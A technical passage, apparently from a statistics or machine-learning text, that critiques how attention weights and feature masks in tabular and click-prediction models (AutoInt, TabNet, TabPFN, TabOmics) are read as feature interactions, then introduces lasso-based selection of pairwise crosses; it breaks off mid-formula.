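InterHAt, a click model from Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Click-Through Rate Prediction through Hierarchical Attention*, extends the idea to larger combinations without listing them. It starts with a vector $x_1^{(j)}$ for each field $j$. At each order $i$ it forms a weighted sum over the fields, multiplies that sum by each field's original vector, and adds the field's current vector:

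$$u_i = \sum_j \alpha_i^{(j)} x_i^{(j)}, \qquad x_{i+1}^{(j)} = u_i \odot x_1^{(j)} + x_i^{(j)} .$$

A final set of attention weights combines $u_1, u_2, \dots$ into the prediction. To explain a row, Li and colleagues find the order with the largest final weight, then the fields with the largest weights at that order. For a rating of *Léon*, these were the genres crime and romance at order two. For *Toy Story 2*, they were release year, animation and children's film at order three. Li and colleagues justified the *Toy Story 2* result afterwards by noting that ticket sales for animated films peaked between 1995 and 2000.

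They also tested attention on synthetic data, where they knew which fields affected clicks. They generated 100,000 records with ten fields and set the click probability to 90% when a chosen group of fields took particular values and 20% otherwise. The groups were a single field, a pair and a triple. Averaged over the records that satisfied the rule, attention was highest on the chosen fields.

This is better evidence than a plausible film example, but it supports only a limited claim. The weights belong to individual fields, so a pair can only be inferred from two fields that score highly together. The pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4), for example, would give high weights to the same four cells as the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 4). The interaction orders aren't cleanly separated either, because each layer carries forward the vectors of the layer before, and the "first-order" vectors come out of a transformer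 that has already mixed the fields. Li and colleagues themselves say that attention only highlights salient features.

### Attention between fields

AutoInt applies the self-attention of language models to the fields of a table. Each field $m$ has an embedding $e_m$, and learned matrices turn it into three further vectors. The query $W_Q e_m$ and the keys $W_K e_k$ of all the fields determine the weights, and the values $W_V e_k$ are the vectors that the layer adds up:

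$$\alpha_{mk} = \frac{\exp\langle W_Q e_m, W_K e_k\rangle}{\sum_{l} \exp\langle W_Q e_m, W_K e_l\rangle}, \qquad \tilde e_m = \sum_{k} \alpha_{mk} W_V e_k .$$

The weights form a square table with one row per receiving field. The entry $\alpha_{mk}$ is the weight on field $k$'s value in the new vector for field $m$. Each row sums to one, including the weight $\alpha_{mm}$ on field $m$'s own value.

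A head is one set of these three matrices. AutoInt runs two heads side by side by default and joins their outputs end to end, so that a field can combine with different partners in each. It then adds a transformed copy of the field's own embedding, known as a residual connection, and applies a ReLU:

$$e_m^{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\tilde e_m + W_{\text{Res}}\, e_m).$$

The new vectors can be fed into another layer, and the default model has three layers. A final linear step joins the vectors of all the fields and converts them to the log-odds of a click.

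In tests by Song and colleagues, AutoInt scored a random positive case above a random negative one 80.6% of the time on Criteo, compared with 79.4% for the attentional factorization machine. Performance rose sharply with the first attention layer and levelled off at three layers. Removing the residual connection lowered this rate on MovieLens-1M from 84.6% to 83.0%.

### The evidence behind the heat maps

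Song and colleagues explained AutoInt with two heat maps of attention weights on MovieLens-1M, which has seven fields: gender, age, occupation, postcode, time of the rating, release date and genre. The first map shows the weights for one film that a user liked, for which the model predicted a probability of 0.89. From this map they picked out the combination of male, aged 18 to 24, and action/thriller. The second map averages the weights over the whole dataset. In it they found strong links between gender and genre, age and genre, and rating time and release date, as well as among gender, age and genre.

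They justify the first map by arguing that young men are very likely to prefer action films and thrillers, and they call the links in the second map explainable rules for recommendation. They did not test whether changing an input moved the prediction as the map implied, nor did they train the model on data with known interactions. The heat maps are therefore plausible, but we can't tell from this evidence whether they are faithful to how the model makes its predictions.

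Some of the readings also go beyond what the cells can show. AutoInt averages the embeddings of a film's genres, so the genre cell cannot separate action from thriller. Each cell covers only two fields, so the cells cannot establish a three-way interaction. A model that adds a gender–genre effect to an age–genre effect could produce the same bright cells without one.

This standard of evidence is common. Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning*, list nine tabular models with interpretable maps of attention or feature relations. The published evidence for eight of those maps was a plausible-looking picture, and for the ninth it was a correlation with another importance measure. Wang and Li (2024), in *A Click-Through Rate Prediction Method Based on Cross-Importance of Multi-Order Features*, criticize AutoInt's interpretability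 but propose another set of learned weights on crosses to fix it.

More recent click models have added parameters that look even more like interaction strengths. *From Scaling to Structured Expressivity* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the Field-Aware Transformer, built at Alibaba, which multiplies each query–key product by a learned weight $w_{f,g}$ for the pair of fields. The model raised click-through rates by 2.33% in live use, and Yan and colleagues say that these weights reveal interpretable interaction patterns. But a large $w_{f,g}$ raises the attention score when the query–key product is positive and lowers it when the product is negative. And when each field has its own query matrix, doubling one field's matrix and halving all of that field's weights leaves every prediction unchanged. The sizes of the weights therefore can't be compared between fields unless a rule fixes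 their scale.

### Why constant attention creates no interaction

Suppose that the weights $\alpha_{mk}$ are fixed numbers that do not vary with the inputs. The embedding $e_k$ depends only on the value of field $k$, so in

$$\tilde e_m = \sum_k \alpha_{mk} W_V e_k$$

each term depends on one field. Every coordinate of the output is therefore additive, and the mixed difference of any two fields is zero. A weight of 0.99 makes no difference to this. Joining several heads end to end keeps the output additive, as do the residual connection before the ReLU and any later linear step.

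The next table illustrates this with single numbers in place of vectors. The gender value is 1 for male and −1 for female, and the genre value is 2 for thriller and 0 for romance. The output is the weighted sum of the two values, with weights that sum to 1.

| Weight on genre | Male, thriller | Male, romance | Female, thriller | Female, romance | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for everyone | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
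| 0.8 for men, 0.4 for women | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.8 |

In the first model, which is additive, a thriller raises the output by 1.6 for both sexes. In the second, it raises the output by 1.6 for men and 0.8 for women, so gender and genre interact. With equal numbers of men and women, the mean attention weight on genre is 0.8 in the first model and 0.6 in the second, so an averaged heat map would wrongly rank the additive model as having the stronger interaction.

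When the weight on genre depends only on gender, as here, the mixed difference has a simple form:

$$\Delta = \big[\alpha(\text{male}) - \alpha(\text{female})\big]\,\big[u(\text{thriller}) - u(\text{romance})\big],$$

where $u$ is the value. The interaction is the change in the weight times the change in the value it multiplies. If either is zero, there is no interaction. In a real attention layer the weight on genre also depends on the genre itself and on every other field, through the softmax, so the formula has more terms. But a layer with no variation in its weights still produces no interaction.

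Non-linear layers are the other source of interactions. Applying a ReLU to the first model changes only the last of its four outputs, from −0.2 to 0, and the mixed difference becomes 0.2. If the model added 1 to each output before the ReLU, no output would be negative and the mixed difference would return to zero. The attention weights are the same in both versions, so a reader cannot tell from them whether the interaction exists. Song and colleagues attribute the non-additivity of AutoInt's combinations to the ReLU, which the heat maps do not show.

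This derivation does not apply to the attentional factorization machine. Its attention weights multiply products of embeddings, so crosses remain even when all the weights are equal.

Changes in attention are better evidence of an interaction than large attention values. *The Credibility Transformer* (2024), which describes a model for car insurance, reports that low bonus-malus scores, which rate drivers on past claims, received less attention in densely populated regions than elsewhere, and concludes that score and density interact strongly. The weight varies with another input, as an interaction inside the attention layer requires. But drivers in dense regions may also differ in age or vehicle, so the comparison should change only the density in each row. The value vectors must also differ enough for the change in weight to affect the output.

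Konstantinov and Utkin (2021), in *Attention-like feature explanation for tabular data*, use attention-like weights to combine several learned curves into one curve per feature. They state that these weights do not indicate a feature's impact. Pairwise effects come from explicit products of the curves.

### Including the value vectors

In AutoInt, the counterpart of the interaction score is the value vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone. In the language model BERT, the markers that separate passages attracted very large weights but contributed little, because the model paired large weights with short vectors (rank correlation −0.69). A small weight can also contribute more than a large one if its vector is long enough. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*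 (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which contributes twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

Length alone is not enough either, because vectors can cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, take direction into account by projecting each weighted vector onto the output $o$:

$$c_j = \frac{\langle o, \alpha_j u_j\rangle}{\lVert o\rVert^2} = \alpha_j\,\frac{\lVert u_j\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert}\,\cos(o,u_j).$$

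These shares sum to one and can be negative. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the vectors (0.2, 0), (2, 1) and (−1, 0) give an output of (0.5, 0.3) and shares of 15%, 115% and −29%. The first vector has the largest weight but supplies only about a seventh of the output, and the third, which has the smallest weight, partly cancels the other two.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared such measures in four language models by deleting the value vectors that each measure ranked highest or lowest and recording how much prediction worsened. Raw attention did worst, attention times length did better, and the projected shares did best. The algebra holds for any attention layer, but the measures were ranked on text, and the ranking could differ on tabular data.

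For click models the most useful direction is the one that changes the prediction. In AutoInt's last layer, it is possible to calculate what each cell of the attention table adds to the log-odds of a given row. Let $G_m$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate of field $m$ that passed the ReLU and a 0 for each one that the ReLU set to zero, and let $w_m$ be the final weights on field $m$'s vector. With the index $h$ for heads, the contribution of field $k$ through field $m$ is

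$$C_{mk} = \sum_h \alpha^{(h)}_{mk}\; w_m^{(h)\top} G_m^{(h)} W_V^{(h)} e_k .$$

These terms, the matching terms for the residual connections, and the constant add up exactly to the log-odds. $C_{mk}$ is thus the equivalent of attention times score, but with a sign and in units of log-odds. It is still not an interaction, because if the attention weights and the ReLU pattern do not vary, the contribution of genre through gender depends only on genre and is part of genre's main effect.

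### Extracting a table of fields

The first step is to save the attention weights of every layer and head for each row, along with the value vectors. For MovieLens-1M, the default AutoInt has three layers, two heads and seven fields, which makes 294 weights per row. Reducing them to one seven-by-seven table requires several choices, and each can change which cell looks strongest.

The meaning of an attention weight depends on its layer. In the first layer, the vector in the genre position contains only genre. After that layer it contains a mixture of all the fields, so a second-layer weight from age to genre connects two mixtures. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) derives that two stacked attention layers already produce combinations of three inputs. Only first-layer weights refer to named pairs of fields, and they don't capture interactions the model builds in later layers. Averaging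 across layers combines weights between single fields with weights between mixtures. Attention can also differ greatly between layers. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) reports that attention in the pretrained model TabPFN was concentrated on the label in layer 3 but on the two informative features in layer 12.

A plain average over heads can also mislead. Each head's weights sum to one in every row of its attention table, even if later layers don't use its output, so an unused head counts as much as an influential one. *TabPFN-Wide* (2025) averages over rows, heads and layers, and notes that the maps vary substantially across all three. It is better to first add up the contributions $C_{mk}$ over heads within each data row, which weights the heads by their effect and lets opposite contributions cancel as they do in the model. The sums can then be averaged over data rows,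 using absolute values if the signs differ between people. The spread over data rows should be reported along with the mean, because an interaction inside the attention layer requires weights that vary.

The attention table is not symmetric, because gender's weight on genre and genre's weight on gender use different queries and keys, and each is normalized within its own row. A mixed difference has no direction, so comparing it with attention requires combining the two weights into one number, such as their mean or the larger of the two. Weights of 0.4 and 0.1 have the same mean as two weights of 0.25, so it is better to report both directions, and to say which field receives the vector, since "from gender to genre" can mean either.

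The diagonal holds each field's weight on itself, so it doesn't measure interactions between pairs. Dubbeldam and colleagues set it to zero and then divide each row by its largest remaining entry. Several fields can then score close to 1 in the same row, which the softmax prevents by making each row sum to 1. However, the division discards how much of its weight a field puts on other fields. Suppose one field puts 0.90 on itself and 0.06 and 0.04 on two others, while another puts 0.10 on itself and 0.54 and 0.36 on two others. After the division, the weights on the other fields become 1 and 0.67 in both rows. Showing the original diagonal beside the rescaled table lets readers spot rows where a field puts most of its weight on itself.

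Weights also shrink as a table gains fields. Equal attention would give each of MovieLens-1M's seven fields a weight of 0.14, but each of Criteo's 39 fields only 0.026. For an attentional factorization machine, the equal share is 0.33 for the three pairs of a MovieLens record and 0.022 for the 45 pairs of a Frappe record. Dividing each weight by the equal share makes the numbers easier to read, but each weight still depends on the scores of the other fields or pairs. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give three fields weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the table gains an exact copy of the first field and the scores stay the same, the weights become 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, with another 0.40 for the copy. The copy adds no information, but it makes the original column appear less important and the two columns together appear more important, with a combined weight of 0.80.

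### What the weights can support in a report

An analyst with only an extracted table can describe the calculation. For AutoInt, the analyst could write, "In the first layer, averaged over both heads and 10,000 test rows, genre received 0.31 of the attention in gender's row, against an equal share of 0.14." For an attentional factorization machine, or AutoInt's last layer, the analyst can also report signed contributions to the prediction and say which rows they come from. The table can also provide a shortlist of pairs to test, as long as the report does not present it as complete, because a pair with little attention may have large value vectors or interact through the ReLU.

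The same table does not show that gender and genre interact strongly, because it gives neither the sign nor the size of an interaction. It also cannot show that young men prefer thrillers, which is a claim about people rather than the model. Researchers have argued for years over whether attention counts as explanation, mostly using experiments on text. To check the interaction for a particular pair in a particular row, one can compute a mixed difference, which takes only four predictions.

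## Reading feature masks and attention in pretrained tabular models

AutoInt's attention table has a cell for every pair of fields. TabNet, FT-Transformer and pretrained models such as TabPFN give only one weight per feature, which ranks the features by how heavily the model appears to use them. This ranking can't show whether two features with large weights interact, although readers often assume they do. In some models, it isn't a reliable guide to the predictions either.

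### TabNet's sequence of masks

Arık and Pfister (2021), in *TabNet*, built a network that processes each row in several steps. Every step multiplies the features by a mask, a set of non-negative weights that sum to one, and passes the result through a small network. The mask at step $i$ is

$$M_i = \mathrm{sparsemax}\big(P_{i-1} \odot h_i(a_{i-1})\big), \qquad P_i = \prod_{j \le i} (\gamma - M_j).$$

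Here $a_{i-1}$ is a vector passed from the previous step, and the trained layer $h_i$ turns it into one score per feature. Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights sum to one. Unlike softmax, it can give a feature a weight of exactly zero.

The prior $P$ discourages the network from reusing features. It starts at one for every feature and falls, relative to the others, for features that earlier masks selected. The setting $\gamma$ controls how strongly. In this invented example, $h$ returns the same three scores at both steps:

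| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from $h$ | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Softmax, for comparison | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| First mask | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Second mask, $\gamma = 1.5$ | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Second mask, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

With $\gamma = 1$, B has a higher weight than A in the second mask and C appears for the first time, although the scores have not changed. A low weight in a late mask may only mean that an earlier step used the feature.

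Each step also produces an output vector $d_i$. TabNet applies a ReLU to these vectors, adds them up and converts the total to a prediction with one linear layer. To get a single ranking for a row, Arık and Pfister weight each mask by the size of its step's output and rescale the result to sum to one:

$$M_{\text{agg},j} \propto \sum_i \eta_i M_{i,j}, \qquad \eta_i = \sum_c \mathrm{ReLU}(d_{i,c}).$$

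The step weight $\eta_i$ ignores the final linear layer. If a step outputs (3, 3) and the final weights are 1 and −1, the step adds nothing to the prediction but still gets a weight of 6 in the ranking. Like attention weights, the aggregate mask has no sign.

Arık and Pfister describe TabNet's feature ranking as consistent with established methods on the Adult table, which is used to predict whether a person's income is high. One of those methods is SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by averaging how much each one changes the prediction when added to different sets of the others. Age is first in both rankings, but marital status is second in SHAP's and ninth in TabNet's. Across the 12 features, the rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.64.

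### Selected together without interacting

If TabNet's masks are the same for every row, each step's output depends only on the features that step selects. The prediction on the log-odds scale is a sum over steps, so two features that never share a step have a mixed difference of zero on that scale.

Features that share a step can interact, but they don't necessarily do so. A ReLU unit can add two binary features or cross them, depending only on its constant, which the mask does not show.

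In a real TabNet, the masks vary between rows, which gives features a second way to interact. A feature selected at step one can change which features step two selects, so it can interact with them without sharing a mask.

Both cases occur in the synthetic tasks that Arık and Pfister used to test the masks. They took the tasks from *Learning to Explain* (2018), with 10,000 training rows each. The task called Syn2 depends on the features $X_3$ to $X_6$. *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) gives its formula as $g = \exp(X_3^2 + X_4^2 + X_5^2 + X_6^2 - 4)$, and *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* (2022) gives the probability of the positive class as $1/(1+g)$. The log-odds are therefore

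$$4 - X_3^2 - X_4^2 - X_5^2 - X_6^2,$$

which contains no interaction at all. If $X_5$ and $X_6$ are zero, for example, moving $X_3$ and $X_4$ from 0 to 1 takes the log-odds from 4 to 3 when either moves alone and to 2 when both do. (In probability the mixed difference is −0.04.) TabNet's masks were almost zero outside these four features, so they identified the relevant columns correctly. A reader who took the four for a combination would be wrong about the log-odds.

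In Syn4, the label depends on the product of $X_1$ and $X_2$ when $X_{11}$ is negative, and on the Syn2 formula otherwise. $X_{11}$ therefore interacts with all six other relevant features, because each affects the label for only one sign of $X_{11}$. But TabNet gave $X_{11}$ a mask of its own, so a reader looking for shared masks would have concluded that the feature with the most interactions in the task acts alone.

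TabNet selected features well for its time. Its AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.892 on Syn2, the best of the seven methods compared. On Syn4 it was 0.776, against 0.558 for a network given all the features without selection. But the published mask images come from models trained on 10 million rows instead of 10,000, because the larger sample gave sharper masks. Few real tables with known answers are that large. In a later comparison of nine deep models on 11 datasets, *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* (Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues, 2021) found that TabNet predicted worse than most, with an average rank of 7.5.

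### Dense masks and a remedy

Si, Cheng and colleagues (2024) report in *InterpreTabNet* that TabNet's masks on real tables are often dense and overlap considerably, so a user cannot tell which features matter at which step. TabNet's training penalizes spread-out masks, but it applies the penalty to each mask separately, so several masks can concentrate on the same features and still incur a low penalty.

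Their remedy is to treat each mask as a random draw from a Gumbel-Softmax distribution, a smooth approximation to picking one category at random. Training then rewards differences between the steps' distributions, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. An automatic search sets the strength of this reward by retraining the model at several values and checking the masks against criteria such as how many features they select and what share of the weight each feature gets.

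The resulting masks are far easier to read. Accuracy rose on four of seven datasets, including Adult (87.4% against 85.6%), and fell on three, including the mushroom table (96.6% against 99.9%). The search criteria measure how legible the masks are, not whether the selected features account for the predictions. The penalty also produces a new model, so the cleaner masks can't be used to explain the original TabNet. Si and colleagues also have GPT-4 turn the masks into written accounts of how the features depend on one another. A language model can write a convincing account of age and occupation from the column names alone, so this step only provides hypotheses.

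Scientists still use TabNet's masks to infer that features matter in combination. In *One scale to rule them all*, Bordieri, Cartechini and colleagues (2026) trained a TabNet-based model on 320 experiments to predict how many cells survive irradiation with protons or carbon ions. Its inputs describe the energy deposited at the scale of DNA, the cell nucleus and the whole particle track. The masks spread their weight over all three scales, and Bordieri and colleagues conclude that the combined contribution of these quantities is essential. They present the design as free of structural bias.

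The prior, though, is a structural bias that pushes later steps away from the features that earlier steps used, so some spread across the scales would be likely even if one scale were enough. Even if all three scales contribute, their effects may be additive. Retraining the model without each scale in turn would be a better test of whether all three are needed, and mixed differences would show whether they interact.

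### Attention from an output token

FT-Transformer, which Gorishniy and colleagues introduced in the same 2021 study, is closer to AutoInt. It turns each feature into a vector and passes the vectors through layers of self-attention. Unlike AutoInt, it adds an extra vector, the output token, which represents no feature, and makes the prediction from that vector alone. The output token's row of the attention table therefore looks like a natural list of feature importances. Gorishniy and colleagues average that row over examples, heads and layers.

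They checked the list against a permutation test, which shuffles one column at a time and measures how much worse the predictions become. They also compared the permutation test with integrated gradients, which adds up the slope of the output along a path from a neutral input to the actual row. Dubbeldam and colleagues summarize the outcome as a high rank correlation between attention and integrated gradients, but the study only correlated each with the permutation test, which is weaker evidence that they agree. If two rankings each have a correlation of 0.7 with a third, the correlation between them can be anything from about −0.02 to 1.

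Even perfect agreement with a permutation test would not show which features interact, because shuffling a column removes its main effect and all its interactions at once. If the output is 1 only when two coin flips differ, both coins get a high importance, but so do two features that each simply add to the output. Also, as in AutoInt, only the first-layer weights refer to single features.

### Label attention in foundation models

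López-García and colleagues built TabOmics, a foundation model for tables of molecular measurements. It represents every cell in the labelled training rows and unlabelled test rows as a vector, and adds a label column with a placeholder in the test rows. Each of its 12 blocks applies attention within rows, where every cell draws on the other cells in its row, including the label, and within columns, where every cell draws on the cells from the training rows. After the last block, a small network converts each test row's label vector into class probabilities.

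The importance score of feature $j$ is the average weight that the label cells give to that feature's cells:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{r=1}^{M} \bar a_r(j), \qquad \bar a_r(j) = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h} a_{lh}(r,j).$$

Here $a_{lh}(r,j)$ is the weight that test row $r$'s label cell gives to feature $j$ in head $h$ of block $l$. The second formula averages these weights over the $L$ blocks and $H$ heads, and the first averages the result over the $M$ test rows. With 12 blocks and six heads, each feature's score averages 72 weights per test row. *TabPFN-Wide*, a version of TabPFN trained further on very wide synthetic tables, uses the same average but includes the training rows. Including those rows made little difference in tests of TabOmics.

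The formula leaves out attention within columns, which the model uses to compare a test row with the labelled examples, and the value vectors that the weights multiply. It also has no term for a pair of features. Averaging causes another problem on one-hot columns, because the score for a category present in one row out of 1,000 almost entirely reflects the 999 rows where it is absent.

### Columns without a weight of their own

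The score makes sense only if each column has its own vector, which is not the case in several foundation models. By default, the second version of TabPFN puts several columns into one vector, adds derived features and may drop some of the original ones. If age and income share a vector with a weight of 0.3, there is no rule for dividing the 0.3 between them. They can also interact inside the layers that process their shared vector, without any attention between them. The TabPFN-Wide team turned off grouping and the other modifications, both in training and when reading the scores.

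TabICL, another such model, has a different obstacle. Dubbeldam and colleagues point out that it uses rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the column's position. Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0) before rotation, and each position adds 30 degrees. Their inner product is 0.87 if the columns are neighbours and zero if they are three places apart. The attention between two columns therefore depends partly on their positions in the table, even though column order has no meaning in most tables.

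TabOmics keeps one vector per column but adds a fixed random vector for each position, so that the model can distinguish two columns with the same values. Because these added vectors depend on position, López-García and colleagues shuffled the columns in every test of the scores. An analyst can do the same and average the scores over several orders.

### Attention that finds the informative columns

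When each column has a single weight, the scores often identify the right columns. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, James Hu and Mahdi Ghelichi of TD Bank tested TabPFN on synthetic tables in which two features were informative about the label and the rest were random. With 1,500 training rows and six random features, TabPFN's AUROC was 0.974. As they widened the table step by step to 512 columns, predictions stayed accurate and the two informative features remained the top two by attention. SHAP also ranked these two features highest in the eight-column table.

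Hu and Ghelichi interpret the spread of attention in the middle layers as the model discovering feature interactions. Their measurements do not test this interpretation. They record how much attention the two informative features receive and how highly those features rank, which could be the same whether the label depended on the sum of the two features or on their product.

The study also can't show whether the ranking explains the predictions or merely accompanies them, because the ranking and the predictions were both good in every condition. Changing the attention weights and checking whether the predictions change could distinguish the two, as could finding a case where the ranking is good but the predictions are not.

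### A good ranking beside useless predictions

López-García and colleagues found such a case using synthetic tables with 200 to 30,000 features, of which three, five or seven were informative and the rest noise. They generated 15 tables for each number of features and gave the models only 50 labelled rows. They scored the feature rankings by recovery AUROC, the probability that an informative feature scores above a noise feature, and the predictions by ordinary AUROC on 200 test rows.

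TabOmics's recovery stayed between 0.826 and 0.859 at every width, and TabPFN-Wide's never differed significantly from it. Recovery from a random forest's importance scores fell from 0.728 to 0.532, close to chance. The two foundation models had about equal predictive accuracy up to 5,000 features, with TabPFN-Wide's AUROC falling from 0.781 to 0.691. TabPFN-Wide's AUROC then fell to 0.548 at 20,000 features and to 0.484, no better than guessing, at 30,000. TabOmics's AUROC was 0.636 to 0.652 at these widths.

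At 30,000 features, TabPFN-Wide ranked the informative columns about as well as TabOmics did, but its predictions were useless. Diluted attention may be the cause. Suppose each of five informative features gets 50 times the attention of a noise feature. In a table of 200 features, the five together receive 56% of the attention. In a table of 30,000, they receive 0.8%, and the vectors of 29,995 noise features make up the rest of the weighted sum. Recovery AUROC is a perfect 1 in both tables because it depends only on the order of the features. Limited training width alone does not explain the poor predictions, since TabPFN-Wide had trained on wider tables (up to 5,000 features) than TabOmics had (up to 3,350).

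Whatever the cause, the result shows why identifying the right features is a poor test of faithfulness. The ranking was correct about the data, but it did not show that the model had failed to turn those features into a prediction. Anyone who publishes attention scores should also report the model's accuracy on held-out rows, and readers should place little trust in a weak model's scores as an explanation of its output.

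Recovery AUROC is also a lenient measure. A value of 0.84 means that, on average, 16% of the noise features rank above an informative one, or about 4,800 features in the widest tables. That average could come from four informative features at the very top and a fifth below 80% of the noise, or from five that all rank thousands of places down, too low for anyone to check. The earlier TabPFN-Wide study used a stricter measure, the share of the $k$ informative features found in the top $k$ places, and reported results on a par with a random forest for up to 5,000 features.

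### Gene rankings on cancer data

On real data nobody knows the full list of relevant features, so the TabPFN-Wide team searched the medical literature for the ten genes that received the most attention in each of four cancer datasets. Nine of the ten for breast cancer had a published link to that disease, but only one of the ten for low-grade glioma, a brain tumour, did. They suggest that glioma may have been studied less. The weakness of this method is that a literature search measures plausibility, and its results depend on what other researchers chose to investigate.

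López-García and colleagues replaced the search with three measurements on eight gene-expression tasks. They trained a logistic regression on the top-ranked genes alone, compared the top 100 genes across the five cross-validation folds, and counted genes from PAM50, a set of 50 genes that defines breast cancer subtypes. The overlap in the table is the Jaccard index, the number of genes in both lists divided by the number in either.

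| Ranking | AUROC with top 50 genes | Overlap of top 100 across folds | PAM50 genes in top 10, two breast cancer datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabOmics | 0.955 | 0.34 | 4.8 and 4.2 |
| TabPFN-Wide | 0.956 | 0.38 | 4.2 and 4.4 |
| Random forest | 0.949 | 0.14 | 2.0 and 1.6 |
| ANOVA | 0.927 | 0.61 | 4.0 and 0.2 |
| Random genes | 0.884 | – | – |

The first column is weaker evidence for the attention rankings than it seems. Fifty genes drawn at random reach 0.884 and all the genes reach 0.953, which leaves little room for a ranking to improve on random selection. Also, logistic regression without crosses is additive in the log-odds, so its success with the top genes is evidence that they are useful individually, but not that they interact.

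The PAM50 counts are far above the 0.02 to 0.03 genes expected by chance, but the subtype labels in these datasets were assigned from the PAM50 genes. López-García and colleagues therefore describe the match as agreement with the definition of the labels, not as independent biological validation.

The overlap figures matter most to anyone who wants to move from single genes to pairs. ANOVA, which tests each gene separately for differences between the classes, gives the most stable list, but its top 50 genes predict less well. TabOmics's Jaccard index of 0.34 means that two of its top-100 lists share about 51 genes, even though any two folds share three quarters of their training rows.

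Lists of top-ranked genes overlap less in their pairs than in their single genes. Filtering 20,000 genes down to 100 cuts the number of pairs to test from about 200 million to 4,950. But if two such lists share 51 genes, they share only about 1,275 pairs, roughly a quarter of each list's pairs. An analyst who uses attention scores to choose candidates for interaction tests should therefore combine the lists from several folds, and should expect to miss any pair in which one gene ranks low.

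## Selecting pairwise crosses with a lasso penalty

With attention weights and feature masks, the analyst still has to work out which features act in pairs. A lasso fitted to crosses returns a list of pairs, each with a signed coefficient. Because the fitted model is a sum of features and crosses, the list describes exactly how that model predicts. The list is less certain as a description of the data, since a slightly different penalty, scaling or sample can produce a different list.

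### The all-pairs lasso

The simplest method gives the lasso every feature and every product of two features. Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani (2013), in *A Lasso for Hierarchical Interactions*, call it the all-pairs lasso. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(y_n-\beta_0-\sum_j\beta_j x_{nj}-\sum_{j<k}\theta_{jk}x_{nj}x_{nk}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|+\lambda\sum_{j<k}|\theta_{jk}|.$$

For clicks, the logistic loss replaces the squared error, and each $\theta_{jk}$ is then in units of log-odds.

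If the columns are standardised and uncorrelated, the lasso treats each one as it would a single feature. It moves the column's least-squares coefficient $c$, which equals its average product with the centred outcome, towards zero by $\lambda$:

$$S(c,\lambda)=\mathrm{sign}(c)\,\max(|c|-\lambda,\,0),$$

an operation known as soft-thresholding. With $\lambda = 0.3$, values of 0.9, 0.25 and −0.4 become 0.6, 0 and −0.1. If the columns are correlated, the formula still holds, but $c$ then uses what remains of the outcome after subtracting all the other terms. Each coefficient therefore depends on which other terms are in the model.

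The penalty makes the surviving coefficients too small, and it shrinks the smaller ones proportionally more. In the example, the larger effect was 2.25 times the size of the smaller one before the penalty and six times its size afterwards. An interaction can also be present when its coefficient is zero. The column with 0.25 would have had a coefficient of 0.05 at $\lambda = 0.2$.

### Selecting a whole table of coefficients

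With 500 cities and three devices, the field pair of city and device has 1,500 crosses. The ordinary lasso might keep Lyon with phone and drop Paris with phone, which does not answer whether city and device interact. The group lasso treats all 1,500 coefficients as one vector $\theta_g$ and charges $\lambda\lVert\theta_g\rVert_2$, the square root of the sum of their squares. For uncorrelated standardised columns, the solution is

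$$\theta_g=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\lambda}{\lVert c_g\rVert_2}\Big)\,c_g ,$$

where $c_g$ collects the least-squares coefficients. For example, the vector (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so a penalty of 0.3 multiplies both entries by 0.4 and gives (0.12, 0.16). The ordinary lasso would give (0, 0.1). At a penalty of 0.5 the group lasso sets both to zero, so the table enters or leaves as a whole.

The drawback is that a weak pattern across a whole table can be selected before a strong effect in one cell. A table with 100 entries of 0.05 has length 0.5, and one with a single entry of 0.4 and 99 zeros has length 0.4, so the first enters at a higher penalty. Lim and Hastie raise the same concern about decision trees that split on every level of a field, and say they want to find the strong partial interaction. A report that names a selected field pair should therefore also show which cells have the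 large coefficients.

### hierNet's budget for crosses

The all-pairs lasso can include a cross while leaving out the main effects of both its features. Many statisticians forbid this. Under strong hierarchy, a cross may enter the model only if both of its features have main effects there, and under weak hierarchy only one of them must.

Bien and colleagues build hierarchy into the lasso in their software package hierNet. Their starting point is the constraint $\sum_k|\theta_{jk}|\le|\beta_j|$, which limits the total size of a feature's crosses to the size of its main effect. Minimising under this constraint is hard because it is not convex: $\beta_j=1$ and $\beta_j=-1$ each permit a cross of size 1, but their average, zero, does not. They therefore write the main effect as a difference, $\beta_j=\beta_j^+-\beta_j^-$, and minimise

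$$\text{loss}+\lambda\sum_j(\beta_j^++\beta_j^-)+\lambda\sum_{j<k}|\theta_{jk}|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{k\ne j}|\theta_{jk}|\le\beta_j^++\beta_j^-,\;\;\beta_j^\pm\ge 0 .$$

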